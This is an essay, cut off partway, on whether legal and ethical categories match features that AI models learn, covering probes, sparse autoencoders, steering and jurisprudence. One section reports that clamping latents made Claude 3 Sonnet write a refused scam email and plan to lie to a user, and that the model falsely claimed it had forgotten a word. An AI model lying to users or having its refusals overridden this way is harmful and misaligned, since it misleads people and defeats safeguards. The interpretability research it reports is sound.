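# Do legal and ethical categories match the features that AI models learn?

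## How models represent concepts and how researchers look for them

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model between its input and its output. It matters to law and policy because some remedies involve changing a model's internals. Suppose a court tells a company that its image generator must stop imitating a living painter, or a regulator tells a developer to remove deception from a chatbot. Either company can filter the outputs, train a new model at great expense, or try to find whatever in the existing model corresponds to the painter's style or to deception and change only that. The last option works only if something definite in the model corresponds to the style or to deception.

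Deception and a painter's style are both categories, meaning classes of cases that a law, policy or moral rule treats alike. People defined these categories for human purposes. A model's internal variables come from training, which adjusts its numerical weights, often billions of them, until it predicts text or pictures well. Training doesn't guarantee that these variables match the human categories. Researchers have to test whether they do, and the methods for testing this rest on assumptions of their own.

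### Activations and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand numbers long. This list is called an activation, and it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents and may use in its computation, such as the text being in French. A feature can correspond to a direction in this space, with how far an activation extends along that direction representing how strongly the feature is present.

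The idea that features correspond to directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Its best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models assign to single words. Take the embedding of "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen", as if one fixed step led from male to female. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wrote the general claim as a sum. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the activation is

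$$h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + \ldots$$

where $w_1$ is the direction of feature 1. For anyone who wants to edit a model this is an attractive picture, since one could subtract the first term and leave the rest alone.

The linear representation hypothesis combines several claims. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) separated three of them: that the representations of text pairs differing only in one concept all differ along a common line, that a linear formula can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change the concept without changing others. They proved that the three are connected in the model's last layer, for concepts that can vary in isolation. English versus French is such a concept, because a translator can switch the language and keep the meaning. It is much less obvious that anyone can change a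 sentence from honest to deceptive without changing anything else.

The evidence that models represent concepts as directions is mixed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found directions for grammatical gender, sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, and truthfulness. It also lists counterexamples, such as some language models that place the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction captures. The claim that every feature is a direction is therefore false, while the claim that some features are directions is nearly impossible to disprove. The survey concludes that a claim of this kind has a definite meaning only when it specifies a model, layer, feature and dataset. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses. A direction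 for "truthfulness" found in one model on one set of sentences is therefore weak evidence about other models or other sentences.

### More features than dimensions

A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a model that handles ordinary text presumably has use for far more features than that. There is a way round the limit if the directions need only be nearly at right angles. The usual measure of the angle is cosine similarity:

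$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), it is 0.6. The number of directions that can fit in a space with every pair's cosine similarity close to 0 grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. When a model uses such directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, this is called superposition.

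In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ each be 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and let the model store only the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. If $h$ is 1, only the first feature is present, and if it is −1, only the second is. If $h$ is 0, either both features are present or neither is. The function ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0, so ReLU($h$) recovers the first feature and ReLU($-h$) the second, except when both are present. If each feature occurs independently on 5% of inputs, both are present on one input in 400, and this readout recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature. A linear readout recovers at most 50%, however rare the features are.

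A poor linear readout does not prove that a feature is absent, since both features in this example are present and almost perfectly recoverable by other means. Deleting the one dimension to remove the first feature also removes the second. In larger spaces, the damage is similar but milder. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, pushing an activation 10 units along one shifts the reading along the other by 3. Elhage and colleagues call this overlap interference. The model can still work despite it because most features are absent from most inputs.

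### Probes and how to score them

The simplest way to look for a named property is a linear probe, a classifier trained on a model's activations for labelled examples. A researcher might collect a thousand honest and a thousand deceptive statements, record the activation $h$ for each, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score $w \cdot h + b$ is high for the deceptive ones. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations.

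Three measures of a detector's quality recur in this literature: precision, recall and AUC. Suppose a probe scans 100 replies, 10 of them deceptive, and raises 12 alarms, 8 of them correct. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 8 out of 12, or 67%. Its recall, the share of true cases that it catches, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Both depend on where the researcher sets the threshold for an alarm. The AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random true case above a random false one, and it does not depend on the threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If two deceptive replies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the deceptive reply scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

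A detector with a high AUC can still be useless when the category is rare. If the same probe, with the same error rates, is run on 10,000 replies of which only 10 are deceptive, it still catches 8 but also raises about 444 false alarms. Its precision falls below 2%, even though its AUC is unchanged.

A probe's result also depends on whether the researcher has guessed which categories the model uses. The standard example is a small language model that learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear probes for black and white pieces on each square were only 62–75% accurate, as Lee and colleagues recount. Probes for "my piece" and "your piece", relative to the player about to move, were 99% accurate. Black and white are sensible categories for a person, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions, but they were the wrong categories to look for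 with a linear probe.

### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, the researcher has to name the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions from activations without labels, and the researcher works out afterwards what each one responds to. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of strengths, one for each unit of the dictionary:

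$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and the ReLU sets most of the strengths to exactly 0. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$, each of length 1, plus a constant $c$:

$$\hat h = c + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

In the basic version, training makes the following loss as small as possible, averaged over a great many activations:

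$$L = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with each unit in use and is weighted by $\lambda$. The SAE therefore has to rebuild each activation accurately from few units.

Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent. The separate word is useful because, as Shi and colleagues stress, a latent is only a candidate, and researchers must still establish whether it corresponds to a feature of the model. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction that uses few active latents, not agreement with human concepts. The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary, which affects which latents it contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe how one latent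 in a small dictionary can be replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary (feature splitting). In a related problem, feature absorption, a general latent does not activate on cases that a more specific one now covers.

### Reading a property and changing it

A successful probe shows that a model's representations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that many properties of the input can be read linearly even from networks with random, untrained weights. A probe can also respond to something that is only correlated with the concept. In an example from Park and colleagues, if French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for gender could learn to respond partly to French. Lee and colleagues therefore distinguish between forming a representation and using it, and showing that a model uses one requires an intervention.

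Researchers intervene in two main ways. In ablation, they remove something, such as a latent or a direction, and measure what changes. They ablate a latent by setting its strength to 0, and they can ablate a direction $v$ of length 1 by replacing the activation $h$ with $h - (h \cdot v)v$, which cancels the component along $v$. In steering, they change the model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations while it runs, for example by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change.

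Ablation can show that a model hardly depends on a neuron that detects a concept well. Shi and colleagues review an experiment in which researchers switched off one neuron (a single entry in a layer's list of numbers) that responded to French text. In a model with 70 million weights, the loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by 8%. In a model with 6.9 billion weights it rose by only 0.2%, so the larger model hardly depended on that neuron. Steering can overstate a direction's importance, because a strong enough push can produce a behaviour through a direction that plays little part in it under ordinary conditions.

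### Image generators

Disputes about artists' styles, likenesses and sexual images mostly concern text-to-image diffusion models. Developers train such a model by adding random noise to captioned pictures and teaching a network to predict the noise. To make a picture, the system first uses a text encoder to turn the prompt into a list of vectors. The denoising network then starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of several steps. At every step, cross-attention layers feed the prompt's vectors into the network's activations so that the picture fits the prompt. Many systems work on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into pixels. Concept erasure changes a model so that it no longer produces or represents a chosen concept, and it can act at several of these points. To erase a painter's style, for example, an engineer can alter the text encoder so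 that it no longer links the painter's name to a particular style, rewrite the cross-attention weights that connect the name to visual content, or retrain the denoising network to treat a prompt with the name like one without it. Some methods instead steer the denoising steps without changing the weights. An edit tied to the name may not work when a user describes the painter's style in other words.

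### The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

In May 2024, it began to look as though developers might be able to find such categories in a commercial model and adjust them one at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a report from the AI company Anthropic, describes three SAEs trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized language model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The team's previous study had used a one-layer model, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large one. It did produce latents that people could interpret. The most famous responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to photographs of it, although the SAEs were trained only on text.

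The team described other latents as responding to topics that regulators and safety researchers care about, including secrecy, treacherous turns, gender bias in professions, scam emails and biological weapons. They then clamped latents, which means holding a latent's strength at a fixed value while the model runs. When they clamped the scam-email latent at 10 times its highest observed value, the model wrote a scam email that it otherwise refused to write. When they clamped the secrecy latent at 5 times its highest observed value, the model's written reasoning contained a plan to lie to the user.

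One case study concerned untruthfulness. When the researchers asked the model to forget a word, it replied that it had, although its architecture does not allow it to forget on request. They looked at which latents were active just before the reply and found one that they described as representing internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped it to twice its maximum activation, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget. Strengthening a latent for openness and honesty had a similar effect. The result encouraged people who hoped to correct deception by changing a model's internal activity, but the researchers got it by strengthening latents for conflict and honesty, rather than by finding a single latent for deception and switching it off.

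The report also gave some evidence that the model used its latents. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latents that most weakened the answer "Sacramento" when switched off included ones for Bryant, California and capitals. Only three of the ten most strongly active latents were among the ten with the largest effect, so a latent's activity was a poor guide to whether the model used it. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked.

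The researchers wrote that a latent for lies shows at most that a model has some representation of lying, not that it can lie or does so. They did not claim to have shown that any latent was useful for safety, and they warned that a different dictionary might group the finer concepts related to dishonesty differently. Their dictionaries were also incomplete. The model could list every London borough, but they found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

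"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports tests of specificity, which is close to precision, for a handful of latents. Another model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how well about a thousand activating passages for each latent fitted its description, and the passages with strong activations fitted well. The researchers found it harder to measure the counterpart of recall, which is how reliably a latent responds whenever its concept is present. They did a basic check on the Golden Gate Bridge latent and left the rest to future work. A company ordered to remove a whole category would need this second measurement most, because the edit may leave in place any case the latent misses.

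## What legal and ethical categories are, and what a match would require

To measure how reliably a latent responds to a category, a researcher needs a set of correctly labeled cases. Almost anyone can label cases for the Golden Gate Bridge, but people who understand the words "vehicle", "rude" or "deceptive" still disagree about particular cases. Legal theorists and philosophers have explained this disagreement in several ways, and each explanation affects what a model would have to represent.

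### Settled cases and debatable ones

Suppose a rule forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. It plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used this example in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) to argue that a general word in a rule has a core of settled meaning, without which people could not communicate rules, and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. A debatable case shares some features with the standard one and lacks others, and new inventions keep producing more of them. Hart held that a judge cannot classify such a case from the facts alone or by deduction from the rule. He argued that someone has to decide, and that a sound decision depends on some view of what the law ought to be.

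Hart later called this property of rules open texture. Verenich (2024), in *Neural Networks in Legal Theory*, describes open-textured concepts as ones whose range is not fixed in advance for every case, but which come with a procedure for extending them through court decisions. Verenich thinks neural networks suit such concepts better than systems of axioms do, because networks learn from examples and can adjust to new ones. But a model's classification of a bicycle as a vehicle has no binding force, unlike a court's ruling, which can bind later courts.

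Hart took the term "open texture" from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. According to Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "open texture" of language*, Waismann was concerned with the potential vagueness of words in extreme, hypothetical circumstances, whereas Hart was mainly making a policy argument that courts should apply rules in a way that leaves judges some discretion. If Bix is right, part of a legal boundary is open because it is better for an institution to settle it later, and even a perfect knowledge of English would not tell us where that part lies.

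Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, thought Hart's account made legal disagreement look shallow. In his view, lawyers who dispute a hard case disagree about what the law already is, and the answer depends on the best interpretation of a community's whole legal practice. A debatable case may therefore have a correct label before anyone decides it, which Hart's account rules out, but finding that label takes an argument about far more than the case itself. On either account, a researcher who tests a model against a legal category should score the settled cases and report the debatable ones separately.

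### Why purpose can override similarity

The legal theorist Lon Fuller argued that a case isn't settled just because it resembles a typical example. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, a reply to Hart's article in the *Harvard Law Review*, Fuller (1958) asked whether the park rule would keep out a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. A working truck closely resembles a typical vehicle, yet it isn't clear that the rule should apply. Fuller thought that a noisy car is an easy case only because it would fall under the rule whatever the rule's purpose was, whether quiet or the safety of people out for a stroll.

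His other example distinguishes similarity from purpose more clearly. A statute makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. The police arrest a passenger who fell asleep sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. They also arrest a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Fuller suggested that a judge could free the passenger and fine the man with the blanket while remaining faithful to the law, whereas a perfect sleep detector would get both cases wrong.

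Courts do decide cases in this way. In *Garner v Burr* (1951), an English farmer had put iron wheels on a chicken coop and pulled it down the road behind his tractor. The law required vehicles to have pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle, but the appeal court held that this one was, since the rule existed partly to protect road surfaces and iron wheels damage them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* entry notes that the answer might differ under a statute that taxed vehicles. If it did, no fixed detector of "vehicle" could match both laws, because it would classify the coop the same way under each.

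In California, bumble bees can count as fish. The state's Fish and Game Code defines "fish" to include invertebrates, which the legislature added in 1969 so that officials could regulate the harvest of animals such as starfish, sea urchins and sponges. In *Almond Alliance of California v. Fish and Game Commission* (2022), growers and pest-control advisers challenged a decision to consider four species of bumble bee for the endangered list. The California Court of Appeal accepted that people commonly understand "fish" to mean aquatic animals, but it held that the legal term also covered invertebrates that live on land. The state had already protected a land snail under the same definition in 1980. A model could easily apply this definition if given it in the prompt, but a model that had learned only the word's ordinary use would have no basis for grouping bees with fish.

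The things an ordinary word covers may also have no single property in common. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was "game", in a passage of the *Philosophical Investigations* that Shawver reproduces in *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*. Board games, card games and ball games are alike in many ways, but a child throwing a ball against a wall neither wins nor loses, and ring-a-ring-a-roses takes little skill. Wittgenstein called these overlapping likenesses family resemblances. He added that people can draw a sharp boundary "for a special purpose", much as someone can define a pace as 75 cm even though the word was already usable without that definition. Legislators draw such a boundary when they define a term.

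A linear probe can identify a family-resemblance category even if no property is common to all its members. Suppose there are six traits, and a thing belongs to the category if it has at least three. One member can have traits 1, 2 and 3 and another traits 4, 5 and 6, so they share none. If each trait has its own direction, a probe that adds up the six strengths and uses a threshold of 2.5 classifies every case correctly. Removing the category would be harder, because the same traits also occur in things outside it.

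Similarity is still useful. Most cars are vehicles under most statutes, and most people asleep in stations at night are the people the rule was aimed at. A model that has learned ordinary resemblance will therefore do well on a test set of ordinary cases. But its score is little evidence of how it will handle cases like the chicken coop, where resemblance and the rule's purpose lead to different answers, and which are the ones likely to end up in court.

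### Words that describe and evaluate

Moral categories raise a further difficulty because some of them describe an act as well as judge it. Calling an act "wrong" condemns it without saying much about what happened, whereas calling it "cruel" or "selfish" also describes it. Bernard Williams called concepts like "cruel" thick. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains, he held that their application is "guided by the world", because it depends on what happened, and also "action-guiding", because it often gives someone a reason to act. T. M. Scanlon quotes Williams's list of examples, which includes "coward", "brutality" and, more relevant here, "lie".

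If the descriptive and evaluative components could be cleanly separated, a researcher could look for the descriptive one and leave the evaluation to people. Philippa Foot's analysis of "rude" gives this idea some support. She argued that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. A common reply is that someone can agree that a performance is an overt sexual display and still refuse to call it "lewd", because they reject the sexual morality that the word usually conveys. Two people who label pictures for a training set may therefore agree on what a picture shows and still label it differently.

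Philosophers often read an argument by John McDowell as showing that no purely neutral description is both necessary and sufficient for applying a thick term, one that both describes and evaluates. If this reading is right, a probe trained on a neutral checklist will misclassify some cases, however careful the list is. A language model could still in principle learn the thick concept itself, as a child does, because it trains on text in which people use these words to evaluate as well as describe. It would then learn the values of the people who wrote the text, which may differ from those of a legislature or a company's ethics board.

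### Institutional facts and combined conditions

Some categories depend on facts that exist only because people accept certain rules. The philosopher John Searle called these institutional facts and analysed them with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper counts as money because an authorised body issued it, and a physically identical forgery does not. Hart described a part of the law that works in a similar way. Rules about contracts, wills and trusts let people create rights and duties if they wish, whereas most criminal law tells people what they must or must not do. An owner uses rules of the first kind to grant a licence to copy a picture, and granting it changes nothing in the picture.

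Many legal categories also require several conditions to hold at once. For example, a hypothetical statute might forbid publishing a nude picture of an identifiable person without that person's consent. It would not forbid a nude picture of someone unidentifiable or a clothed portrait of someone recognisable. In clear cases, a viewer can judge nudity and identifiability from the picture, but not consent, which depends on what the person agreed to.

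### The argument from extrinsic facts

Consent and licences are extrinsic facts, facts that decide whether a case belongs to a category but cannot be read from the content itself. They set a limit on what any model can do with the content alone. The argument runs as follows:

1. Whether some cases belong to the category depends on an extrinsic fact, such as whether the copyright owner granted a licence.
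2. Two cases can therefore have identical content and differ in category. A newspaper with a licence and a website without one can publish the same file, pixel for pixel.
3. A model with fixed weights that receives only the file computes the same activations in both cases. If the computation involves random noise, the noise has no connection with the licence.
4. A probe, a latent or any other readout depends only on the activations, so it has no basis for treating the two cases differently.
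5. No such readout can reliably classify both cases correctly.

The conclusion does not depend on the size of the model or the quality of the interpretability method. For a picture $x$, let $p(x)$ be the share of its uses that fall in the category. A model that sees only the picture does best by giving every use the more common label, which is wrong for a share $\min(p(x), 1-p(x))$ of them. If 70% of the uses of a photograph have a licence, the model will be wrong at least 30% of the time. Averaging this error over all pictures gives the lowest error rate that any method can reach from the pictures alone. Training on labelled examples pushes a network towards the best prediction that its inputs allow (Freiesleben, 2023, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*), and the inputs here leave out the licence.

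A model can also lose information it has received. In the two-feature example from Shi and colleagues, the activation is 0 both when the two features are present and when neither is. A second dimension would separate these two cases, but extra dimensions would not help with the licence, because that information never entered the model.

One objection to the second premise is that a real system receives more than a picture. A user can write in the prompt that the owner has given permission, or the developer can connect the model to a register of licences. The inputs for permitted and unpermitted uses then differ, and a probe may separate them. But the prompt gives the model only a statement about permission, and a user who lies produces the same input as one who tells the truth, so the argument still applies to the prompt and picture together. A trustworthy register solves the problem because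 it supplies the missing fact. It helps less with an edit to the model's weights, because the developer makes the edit once and the owner can grant or withdraw permission later.

Another objection is that the model could use correlates of licensing. A picture agency's watermark often means that nobody has paid for the copy, and amateur lighting may make a commercial licence less likely. Such cues can lower the average error across different pictures, but they cannot separate a licensed copy from an identical unlicensed one, and they fail when the correlation changes. Freiesleben cites a well-known classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A watermark detector has the same weakness, since anyone can crop the mark out. A licence holder whose copy looks unlicensed would also have good reason to complain, because the copy's legal status depends on the licence,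 not on how the copy looks.

The argument applies only to the extent that a category depends on something outside the input. It may hardly affect a rule about nudity as such. Deception is more complicated, because a lie and an honest mistake can use identical words. When a model reads text that somebody else wrote, the author's belief is a fact outside the input. But when the model itself produces the sentence, the same words can follow from different prompts and different activations, so lying and being mistaken could differ inside the model even when the text is the same.

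### Tests of a match

For categories that the input does settle, a match still needs a definition. Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active when the model receives instances of the concept, and removing or altering it must remove or alter the concept's role in the model's predictions. A company that wants to edit a model needs a more detailed standard, because a representation can meet both conditions approximately and still be a poor target for editing.

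For a learned feature to match a legal or ethical category, some readout of the model's activations must at least separate cases inside the category from cases outside it. The representation must respond to all the cases in the category (recall) and only to those cases (precision), judged against labels from people who understand the relevant law or moral rule. It should also be one unit, such as a single latent or direction, because if there are many units and a researcher edits one, the others may still have the same effect. Changing the representation must change the model's behaviour towards the category. All of this must also hold in contexts that the researcher did not use to find the representation.

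A feature can meet one of these requirements and fail another, as Freiesleben's review of network dissection shows. This method, published in 2017, compares the regions of a picture that activate a unit of an image classifier with the regions that people have marked as showing a concept. It scores each match by intersection over union, which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. The best examples the researchers showed scored about 30%, and 4% was enough to count as a match. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". When researchers later removed individual units, accuracy on the affected class fell by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 airplane units would do little to stop the network from recognising aeroplanes. This evidence counts against single units in older image classifiers, but it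 doesn't settle whether a direction that runs across many units would do better.

The name people give a unit is weak evidence of a match. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with BERT, an early language model, in which annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction. They found patterns in 80% of the sets for the model's own coordinates, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. Annotators gave one coordinate three confident but incompatible descriptions when they looked at sentences from three different collections. Testing a description on new text would have exposed the problem. Labelled examples don't fully prevent such mistakes either. Freiesleben warns that if the basketballs in a researcher's examples are the only orange objects, the direction found for "basketball" may represent orange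 instead.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a researcher has 100,000 passages, of which 1,000 belong to a category. A latent fires on 900 passages, 720 of which belong to the category.

| | In the category | Outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Latent is silent | 280 | 98,820 | 99,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The precision is 720 out of 900, or 80%, and the recall is 720 out of 1,000, or 72%. Even if the developer's removal of the latent works perfectly wherever it fires, the edit misses 280 cases it should have changed and disturbs 180 it should have left alone. The intersection over union, with passages in place of picture regions, is 720 out of 1,180, or 61%, which would be an outstanding match by the standard of network dissection.

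The latent looks much better when judged by overall accuracy. It classifies 99.54% of the passages correctly, but a detector that never fired would classify 99% correctly.

Another latent might fire on 2,000 passages and catch 950 of the 1,000 cases. Its recall is 95% and its precision 47.5%, so removing it would miss only 50 cases but disturb 1,050 other passages. The choice between the two latents depends on whether missing cases or disturbing other passages does more harm. Interpretability research cannot answer that, because it depends on the purpose of the rule.

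The scores also depend on how the law defines the category. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 passages in the category were debatable, that the first latent fires on 20 of them, and that a court then rules that none of the 100 belongs. The category shrinks to 900 passages, and it includes 700 of the 900 passages on which the latent fires, so precision and recall both become 78%. Recall rises by six points without any change to the model.

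### How strong a claim the evidence supports

Precision and recall describe how well a representation fits a category. A separate matter is how much a researcher has shown about the representation itself. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature:

| Level | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| L1, representation | Some readout of the activation predicts the feature better than a chosen predictor that ignores the activation |
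| L2, accessibility | A readout of a stated type recovers the feature's value to a stated accuracy |
| L3, identification | The method recovers the feature's own direction, apart from order, sign and scale |
| L4, functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation |
| L5, causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
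| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account correctly predicts the effects of changes that played no part in building it |

The measure of accuracy at L2 compares a readout $\psi(h)$ with the feature's true value $f$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f - \psi(h))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect recovery, and a readout that always gives the average value scores 0. In the worked example, let $f$ be 1 for passages in the category and 0 for the rest. The variance of $f$ is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If the readout is 1 when the latent fires and 0 when it doesn't, it is wrong on 460 of the 100,000 passages, so $R^2$ is 1 − 0.0046/0.0099, or about 0.54. The latent easily supports a claim at L1. Whether it reaches L2 depends on the minimum $R^2$ the researcher has specified, and a minimum of 0.9 would exclude it.

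Meeting one level does not guarantee meeting the levels below it. A readout can recover a feature's value even if no one knows the feature's own direction, and a replacement can preserve the model's outputs without reproducing how the model computes them. Even a correct direction may be of little use for control. Shi and colleagues describe a toy experiment with known features, 22 of which closely matched a direction in the dictionary. For 2 of the 22, the matching latent never activated when the feature was present, and in a deliberately degraded dictionary this happened for up to 17.

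By Shi and colleagues' grading, clamping experiments like those on Claude 3 Sonnet support claims at L5, but only for the individual interventions researchers tried. A feature can also reach a high level without being the one a lawyer needs. For example, if changing a direction that represents orange changes how the model treats orange things, the evidence that the direction has a causal role may be excellent, but the direction still doesn't represent "basketball". The levels apply to claims about a feature of the model, and only a comparison with properly labelled cases can show that the feature has the same boundary as the category.

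### Five forms of mismatch

A representation can be too wide, covering other things besides the category. When a sparse autoencoder has too few latents, training can merge correlated features into a single latent, which might then respond both to fraud and to ordinary sales talk. Using more latents might separate the two. But Shi and colleagues caution that a model can itself merge features that usually occur together, in which case the developer would have to change the model.

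The opposite fault is a representation that is too narrow and does not activate for part of the category. Feature absorption is one cause. The strongest activations can still look entirely convincing, because the errors are in cases where the latent does not activate.

In other models the category may be spread across many units, like "airplane" in network dissection. Suppose that in the worked example four more latents cover the 280 missed cases, each firing on 100 passages of which 70 belong to the category, with no overlap. Removing all five latents affects all 1,000 cases, but it also affects 300 passages outside the category instead of 180, and the researcher has to find all five.

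A category can also be a conjunction of parts that the model represents separately. Suppose that two of the conditions in the invented statute on nude pictures, nudity and an identifiable person, have the directions $w_1$ and $w_2$, at right angles and each of length 1. The activation is $w_1$ for an anonymous nude, $w_2$ for a clothed portrait and $w_1 + w_2$ for a nude picture of an identifiable person. A probe that adds the two strengths gives scores of 1, 1 and 2, so a threshold of 1.5 picks out the conjunction exactly. If the developer then ablates the probe's direction, the activation for the nude picture of an identifiable person becomes zero, as intended. But the activation for the anonymous nude changes from $w_1$ to $(w_1 - w_2)/2$, which halves the strength of nudity and gives the identifiable person a strength of −0.5. The activation for the clothed portrait likewise changes from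 $w_2$ to $(w_2 - w_1)/2$. An edit that acts only when the score exceeds 1.5 would avoid this. Perfect precision and recall for a probe therefore do not guarantee that its direction can be removed without affecting other pictures. Sparse autoencoders can also have the reverse problem, because their training favours few active latents, so one latent may stand for a combination of concepts when the legal category involves only one of them.

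Finally, the category may depend on extrinsic facts, in which case no improvement to the model's representation of the content is enough for a match. Suppose a detector flags every nude picture of an identifiable person and nothing else. Its recall under the invented statute is 100%, because it flags every unlawful picture. Its precision is the share of flagged pictures that somebody published without consent. If that share is 40%, the other 60% are lawful, and the pictures themselves may not show which ones.

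## Reasons to expect or doubt that models share human categories

There is a serious argument that such mismatches should be uncommon. It has three steps:

1. The world has regularities that anything good at predicting it has to capture.
2. Human words name many of these regularities, because people have to predict the same world.
3. A model trained to predict human text or captioned pictures will therefore form internal units that correspond to human words.

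Each step needs its own evidence, and so does the extension from words like "bird" to words like "infringement".

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made a version of this argument in 2021 in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. A litre of gas contains more than 10²² molecules, yet someone across the room can predict almost all of its effects from a few quantities such as temperature and pressure, because collisions quickly scramble the other information about the molecules. Wentworth conjectured that most physical systems have a similarly compact summary, that everyday human concepts are these summaries, and that a wide variety of learning systems will learn roughly the same ones.

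The gas example is good evidence for the first step. It also shows that the argument best suits what philosophers call natural kinds, which are categories that exist independently of human goals. Freiesleben gives the chemical elements as an example. The philosopher W. V. Quine thought people had an inborn ability to find natural kinds. Freiesleben notes that if networks without that ability arrived at the same concepts, this would suggest that people also form theirs by solving prediction problems.

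The second step is only partly true. Image classifiers also rely on texture patterns that predict an object's class but that people do not use. These patterns are real regularities, so a model can improve its predictions by learning them as well as human concepts. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones.

### Agreement between models

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that large models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh and colleagues compared two models by giving both the same items and listing each item's nearest neighbours in each model's space of activations. If the two lists of ten neighbours for a photograph of a harbour share four items, the agreement for that photograph is 0.4. Vision models that performed better on a range of tasks agreed more with one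 another. To compare language models with vision models, the researchers gave the language models captions of the photographs that the vision models received. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the shortfall from 1 was mostly noise or a real difference.

Scores that compare models' neurons can understate how much the models agree. Suppose two models both represent French text, dogs and cars, but one has a neuron for French and dogs and the other has a neuron for French and cars. Comparing their neurons will make the models look less alike than they are. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, replaced the neurons of toy models with the latents of sparse autoencoders and found that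 agreement typically rose. They saw similar increases when comparing vision networks with one another and with brains.

This evidence supports the claim that good predictors converge, but they need not converge on human categories. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues found that language models with different designs and training share overlaps between features, and that these overlaps affect the models' behaviour even though people cannot fully make sense of them. A list of nearest neighbours also doesn't mark where one category ends and another begins, so two models could arrange a million pictures identically without either having a unit that separates lawful ones from unlawful ones.

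### Comparing human and model judgements

Psychologists study human concepts by showing people three objects and asking which is the odd one out. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Du, Fu and colleagues gave this task to language models and to models that also accept images. From 4.7 million answers about 1,854 objects, they derived 66 dimensions that accounted for the models' choices. People could interpret the dimensions, and the objects clustered much as they do in human judgements. This is direct evidence that models learn distinctions that people have words for, at least among ordinary objects.

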